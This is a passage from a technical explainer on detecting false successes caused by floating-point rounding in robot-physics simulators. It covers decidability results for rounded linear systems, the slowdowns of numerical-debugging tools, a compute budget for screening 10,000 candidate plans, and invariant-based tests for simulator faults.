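Smaller differences between rates take more runs to detect. Detecting a drop from 60% to 50% with 80% probability takes about 385 runs in each precision at the usual 5% significance level. Equal rates don't rule out a fault in the simulator, because a fault like the PhysX threshold can affect every precision equally.

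### What is proved about systems that round at every step

Sampling gives only statistical answers. *Reachability in Dynamical Systems with Rounding* (Baier, Funke and colleagues, 2020) examines whether a program could decide the outcome with certainty for linear systems that multiply their state by a fixed matrix at each step and round the result to a fixed grid. The program would have to decide whether the state ever reaches a given target point.

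Without rounding, an algorithm can solve the problem in time that grows polynomially with its size. Baier and colleagues proved that with rounding, the problem is PSPACE-complete if the system is hyperbolic, which here means that no eigenvalue of the matrix has absolute value 1. PSPACE-complete problems are among the hardest that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, and nobody knows a fast general method for them.

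Far from the origin, the system's growth or shrinkage outweighs the rounding, so the algorithm can search within a bounded region that contains finitely many grid points. It follows the path until the path hits the target, leaves the region for good, or must have repeated a point. Both the number of grid points and the number of steps can be exponential in the size of the input.

Baier and colleagues solved the problem for non-hyperbolic systems only under certain rounding rules, after a change of coordinates. They left it open for rounding to nearest, even for a rotation in the plane.

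These results don't cover contact simulators, which are neither linear nor smooth. A twenty-second episode doesn't need them either, because running its 5,000 steps shows the outcome for one starting state in one number format. They matter for claims without a time limit, such as that an arm will never cross a safety fence. Baier and colleagues note that even for linear systems with rounding, it was still an open question whether any algorithm can always decide if the state ever crosses a given plane.

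## What the checks cost and how to combine them

The computing time for a batch of perturbed runs is the slowdown of one run multiplied by the number of runs, measured in ordinary runs. One perturbed run may take 40 times as long as an ordinary run, and a useful batch contains dozens of them. A team can usually apply every check described so far to a single recorded success, but not to each of 10,000 candidate plans from an optimiser.

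### The slowdown of one run

The published slowdowns come from different programs and processors. Eberhart, Brajard and colleagues (2015) timed CADNA in *High Performance Numerical Validation using Stochastic Arithmetic*. De Oliveira Castro's slides *Verificarlo: Numerical debugger and optimizer* (2024) give figures for Verificarlo. Courbet compared four tools on Kahan's compensated sum, and Gonzalez-Pepe and colleagues timed neural networks. *Mixing Condition Numbers and Oracles for Accurate Floating-point Debugging* quotes figures for three shadow-value tools, including FPSanitizer, which computes its shadow values with the MPFR library. The GPU row gives hardware ratios from NVIDIA's *Compute Capabilities*. None of these sources reports timings for a whole simulator in quadruple or arbitrary precision, so the last two rows are assumptions.

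| Check | Program and precision | Processor and year | Slowdown of one run | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CADNA 1.1.9 | Four small programs, binary32 | Xeon E3-1275, 2015 | 44–114 | Eberhart and colleagues |
| CADNA, faster version | The same four | Xeon E3-1275, 2015 | 8–19 | Eberhart and colleagues |
| CADNA with all reports on | Repeated additions, binary32 | Xeon E3-1275, 2015 | 168–296 | Eberhart and colleagues |
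| Verificarlo | Kahan's sum, binary32 | Not given, 2024 | 5–6 | De Oliveira Castro |
| Verificarlo | Kahan's sum, binary64 | Not given, 2024 | 48–78 | De Oliveira Castro |
| Verificarlo | Linear solver, binary64 | Not given, 2024 | 160–216 | De Oliveira Castro |
| Verificarlo | Kahan's sum, binary32 | Xeon E5, 2021 | 40 | Courbet |
| Verrou | Kahan's sum, binary32 | Xeon E5, 2021 | 35 | Courbet |
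| Verrou | Neural networks | Not given, 2026 | 10–1,000 | Gonzalez-Pepe and colleagues |
| Fuzzy PyTorch with PRISM | Three neural networks, binary32 | Xeon Gold 6130 and AMD servers, 2026 | 5–60 times faster than Verrou | Gonzalez-Pepe and colleagues |
| NSan | Kahan's sum, binary32 with binary64 shadows | Xeon E5, 2021 | 2.3 | Courbet |
| NSan | Kahan's sum, binary64 with quadruple shadows | Xeon E5, 2021 | 17 | Courbet |
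| NSan | Six SPECfp2006 programs, in their own formats | Xeon E5, 2021 | 30–135 | Courbet |
| FpDebug | Five SPECfp2006 programs, in their own formats | Xeon E5, 2021 | 345–914 | Courbet |
| EFTSanitizer, FPSanitizer, Herbgrind | Not given | Not given, 2025 | 12, 111 and 574 | *Mixing Condition Numbers and Oracles for Accurate Floating-point Debugging* |
| binary64 instead of binary32 | Any | Ordinary processor | Up to about 2 | Hardware limit |
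| binary64 instead of binary32 | Any | NVIDIA GPUs, 2026 | Up to 2–64, depending on the model | NVIDIA |
| Quadruple precision | Whole simulator | Ordinary processor | 50 | Assumption |
| Arbitrary precision, a few hundred bits | Whole simulator | Ordinary processor | 200 | Assumption |

Verificarlo's slowdown is usually quoted as 6 times in binary32 to 160 times in binary64, but that range reflects both the precision and the program. On the same sum, the slowdown rises from about 6 in binary32 to 48 in binary64, because the extra precision Verificarlo needs for binary64 has to come from software. The rest of the range comes from the choice of program. On the linear solver, Verificarlo was 8 times slower than the plain program even with the noise switched off. The tool's version and settings can also make a large difference, as in Courbet's figure of 40 for a binary32 sum. A team should time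 its own simulator before planning a large batch.

CADNA's older version was slow partly because it repeatedly switched the processor's rounding direction, which empties the queue of operations in progress. The faster version sets the direction once and flips signs to round the other way. For example, to round 11.1556 up to three digits, it can round −11.1556 down to −11.2 and remove the minus sign. Eberhart and colleagues obtained the 8 to 19 with CADNA set to check only multiplications and divisions. For a plan, the reports of unstable branches matter more, so the real cost may be higher.

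Small loops can also understate a tool's slowdown. NSan slowed a binary64 sum by a factor of 17, but it slowed whole SPECfp2006 programs, which are more like a physics engine, by factors of 30 to 135. That range excludes a program whose original run took only 0.01 seconds.

Fuzzy PyTorch's reported speedups are relative to Verrou, so they don't measure how much slower it is than running the network unperturbed. If Verrou makes a network 300 times slower, a tool 60 times faster than Verrou still makes it 5 times slower. The speedup also varies by network. Up-down rounding was 60 times faster than Verrou on the brain-scan model but only 5.7 times faster on the speech model, where stochastic rounding was 7.9 times faster. Gonzalez-Pepe and colleagues attribute stochastic rounding's advantage there to the speech model's heavier computation, because stochastic rounding skips exact operations while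 up-down rounding perturbs every operation.

### Double precision on graphics processors

On an ordinary processor, a vector instruction handles half as many binary64 numbers as binary32 numbers, so a binary64 rerun should take at most about twice as long. On many GPUs, the slowdown can be much larger. According to NVIDIA, the GB202, the chip in the GeForce RTX 5090, runs binary64 operations at 1/64 of its binary32 rate. Each of its processing blocks has 128 units for binary32 and two for binary64, which are included only so that programs containing binary64 code run correctly.

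The gap between binary32 and binary64 speed is often smaller on data-centre chips. NVIDIA lists the Rubin GPU at 130 trillion binary32 operations per second and 33 trillion in binary64, a ratio of about 4 to 1. But the data-centre design that NVIDIA numbers 10.3 also has the 64-to-1 ratio.

These ratios apply to arithmetic alone. A simulator also spends time moving data, and binary64 only doubles the amount of data, so the real slowdown will usually be well below 64. Rerunning on an ordinary processor may still be faster, but the team would then also need a binary32 run on that processor for comparison.

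### The number of runs, and what can run at once

Courbet multiplied Verificarlo's slowdown of 40 by the 1,000 runs its developers had used, which gave a total slowdown of 40,000, compared with 2.3 for a single NSan run. The gap is smaller when checking only whether an outcome flips, because 59 runs without a flip are enough to support a flip probability below 5%, and they take as long as 59 × 40, or 2,360, ordinary runs. CADNA and the shadow-value tools need only one run each, but that run follows a single path through the program. Even at a slowdown of 135, an NSan run takes less time than four perturbed runs, so using it to list suspicious branches before a batch adds little time.

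Perturbed runs don't depend on each other, so 59 processor cores can each do one with a different seed. The total computation stays the same, but the whole batch takes about as long as one perturbed run, which cuts the wait from the time of 2,360 ordinary runs to the time of 40.

Parallelism inside a run is harder to keep. Verrou runs on Valgrind, which runs threads one at a time, so its 35-fold slowdown could become about 280-fold for a simulator that normally makes full use of eight threads. In Courbet's tests, NSan sped up with more threads as the original program did, while Verificarlo's noise made extra threads counterproductive. PRISM avoids this by giving each thread its own random generator. For the other tools, the simplest remedy is to run many single-threaded copies in parallel.

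A higher-precision rerun can't be split into stretches of simulated time that run in parallel, because each step needs the result of the previous one. If an ordinary run takes 10 seconds, a rerun that takes 200 times as long needs 33 minutes. Reruns of different plans can still run at the same time on different cores.

### Memory and preparation

Perturbed runs need little extra memory individually, but 59 at once need 59 copies of the simulator's state. The other checks store more for each number:

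| Check | Memory for numbers | Preparation |
|---|---|---|
| CADNA | About 4 times, for three values and an integer | Add the library, start it, replace every floating-point type, change the output statements and print the final report |
| Verificarlo | About the same in each run | Recompile the simulator and its libraries |
| Verrou | No shadow values | None for the program, apart from a list of exclusions |
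| NSan | 4 times | Recompile with LLVM |
| binary64 | Twice that of binary32 | Change a compile option or the number types |
| 1,000-bit arithmetic | At least 16 times that of binary64 | Replace the number type everywhere, including in the libraries |

NSan's factor of 4 comes from keeping three extra bytes for each original byte, two for the shadow value and one for the type of number stored there.

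For a single plan, preparation can take longer than the computing. Verrou is then a good first choice despite its slowdown, because an engineer can try it the same day. For thousands of plans, a week of recompiling or vectorising can save more time than it takes.

### A budget for 10,000 plans

Suppose a search has produced 10,000 plans that each succeeded once in binary32, and the team wants ten it can rely on. **Every computing time and failure share in this example is an assumption.** The unit of computing time is one ordinary run, which takes 10 seconds on one core of an ordinary processor.

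| Stage | Plans entering | Assumed cost per run | Assumed result | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged repeat | 10,000 | 1 | 500 fail | 10,000 |
| binary64 rerun | 9,500 | 2 | 1,500 fail | 19,000 |
| Up to 59 perturbed runs | 8,000 | 40 | 2,000 flip, after ten runs on average | 14,960,000 |
| Arbitrary precision, at two precisions | 10 | 200 | The two runs agree | 4,000 |

The checks take about as much compute as 15 million ordinary runs, or 41,600 core-hours in total. The perturbed runs account for 99.8% of that, so sending fewer plans to that stage would reduce it most.

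Most of the 6,000 plans that pass the perturbed runs are of no use to a team that wants ten. After the binary64 reruns, it could rank the 8,000 survivors by score and test only the best 100. To keep the chance of accepting any plan with a flip probability of 5% or more below 5% across all 100, each needs 149 clean runs. This costs at most 100 × 149 × 40, or 596,000. The other stages stay as they were:

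| Order | Total cost in ordinary runs | Core-hours |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat, binary64, perturbed runs for all 8,000 survivors, arbitrary precision for ten | 15.0 million | 41,600 |
| Perturbed runs first, for all 10,000 | 17.7 million | 49,300 |
| Arbitrary precision for all 8,000 before the perturbed runs | 18.2 million | 50,500 |
| Repeat, binary64, perturbed runs for the best 100 only, arbitrary precision for ten | 0.63 million | 1,750 |

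The second row assumes that half of the 2,000 plans the quick reruns would have rejected also flip, again after ten runs on average, and that the other half pass all 59 runs. The third row assumes that arbitrary precision rejects no plans. If it rejected more than about a fifth of the plans, it would save more computation in perturbed runs than it used.

Ranking the plans before the perturbed runs cuts the computation by a factor of 24. It also selects the plans most likely to have benefited from a numerical fault, so many of the 100 may flip. If the team then tests the next 100, it has to count all 200 when it sets the number of runs.

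The unchanged repeat should come before the binary64 rerun, because without it a team can't tell an effect of precision from ordinary variation. The binary64 rerun rejects more plans per unit of compute, but putting it first would save fewer than 600 ordinary runs.

On a GPU with the 64-to-1 ratio, the binary64 stage could use up to 608,000 units of compute instead of 19,000. That would nearly double the smallest budget, so the team should either run this stage on another processor or rank the plans first.

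The early stages also discard some good plans. A single rerun has a 10% chance of rejecting a sound plan that succeeds in 90% of its runs. A team can accept that loss with 10,000 candidates, but should investigate each failure if it has only three.

### What each stage leaves behind

Repeating a run unchanged filters out successes that vary with thread timing or an unrecorded setting. It cannot detect results that are arbitrary but reproducible, such as the Europlexus column that always buckled to the same side.

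The binary64 rerun removes many successes that came from a stalled clock, an absorbed movement or an overflow in binary32. A fragile plan that succeeds half the time still has a 50% chance of passing this rerun, but almost no chance of passing all 59 perturbed runs.

The rounding problems that perturbed runs miss are mostly rare flips and errors that the noise can't reproduce. Rerunning in arbitrary precision catches some of those errors, including cases where binary64 was too inaccurate and the noise averaged out a systematic error. It does little to catch rare flips, because it adds only one or two trajectories.

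Some false successes pass all four stages. A fixed threshold like the one in PhysX gives the same wrong answer in every format, and so does the drag formula that leaves a moving body in place. Errors in the physics or the success check also go undetected. Detecting these problems requires comparing the simulation with something other than another run of the same code.

### Testing what the physics should conserve

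Gebrekidan and Gebrerufael developed such a test in *Diagnosing Faults in Reinforcement Learning Simulators with Canonical Polynomial Invariants* (2026). A polynomial invariant is an equation in the simulator's variables that correct physics always satisfies. If a simulator reports an angle through its cosine c and sine s, c² + s² − 1 must be zero in every state. The energy of a frictionless pendulum must stay constant throughout a run, whatever its initial value.

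The test calculates how far a trajectory violates each invariant, relative to the size of the numbers involved, and flags any invariant whose violation is significantly larger than in a trusted reference simulator. Each invariant describes a particular physical relation, so a flag also indicates what is wrong.

Gebrekidan and Gebrerufael planted 15 faults in two simple simulators, a two-link pendulum called Acrobot and a robot arm called Reacher. The faults included wrong masses, a missing force term and swapped observations. On noise-free data, the test detected all 15, identified the violated relation for each and raised no alarm on two healthy simulators. With noise of 0.001 in the observations, it detected 12. A direct comparison of trajectories from identical starts also detected all 15 but couldn't identify the violated relation. Most of the benefit came from a good list of invariants,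 since an ordinary statistical test given the same violations located 14 of the 15.

They then compared 350 pairs of software releases across 11 simulated tasks. They found no change in the physics but did find an inconsistency in Reacher, whose observations combined the joint angles from the end of a time step with a fingertip position from slightly earlier. The mismatch was about 10^-8, and one extra function call reduced it to about 10^-17. Higher precision would not have removed it, because the two values came from different moments. In binary32, rounding errors of up to 6 × 10^-8 would probably have hidden the mismatch.

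Integration error limits how small an error the test can locate. Acrobot normally uses steps of 0.2 seconds, and its energy drifts by 0.36% even when the physics is right. At that step size, the test could not locate even a 30% error in a mass or length. With steps of 0.05 seconds, the drift fell to about 0.0004%, and the test located errors of 0.1%. A team therefore has to measure the normal drift before it sets a limit.

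The method needs known invariants, and it doesn't yet cover walking or other tasks with many contacts. For those, a team can write simpler balance checks by hand. These four would probably catch faults described earlier:

| Balance | Fault it could expose |
|---|---|
| The clock equals the number of steps times the step length | The binary32 clock that stalls after 36 hours |
| The distance moved equals the average speed times the time | The drag formula that leaves a moving body in place |
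| The change in momentum equals the total force times the time | Feldt's overflow, if the aircraft slowed down while its recorded braking force was zero |
| An object that touches nothing moving doesn't gain energy | The can that PhysX threw out of the basket |

The last imbalance would be easy to detect. When the can's speed jumped from 0.2 to 22 m/s, its kinetic energy rose by about 242 joules per kilogram, but gravity could have supplied at most 0.008 joules per kilogram in one 4-millisecond step at the original speed.

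These checks need only a few operations per object per step, and they can use the log of the original run if it includes the forces. They can therefore come before the unchanged repeat and cover all 10,000 plans. But they can't replace the perturbed runs, because the Europlexus column satisfies the same balances whichever way it buckles.
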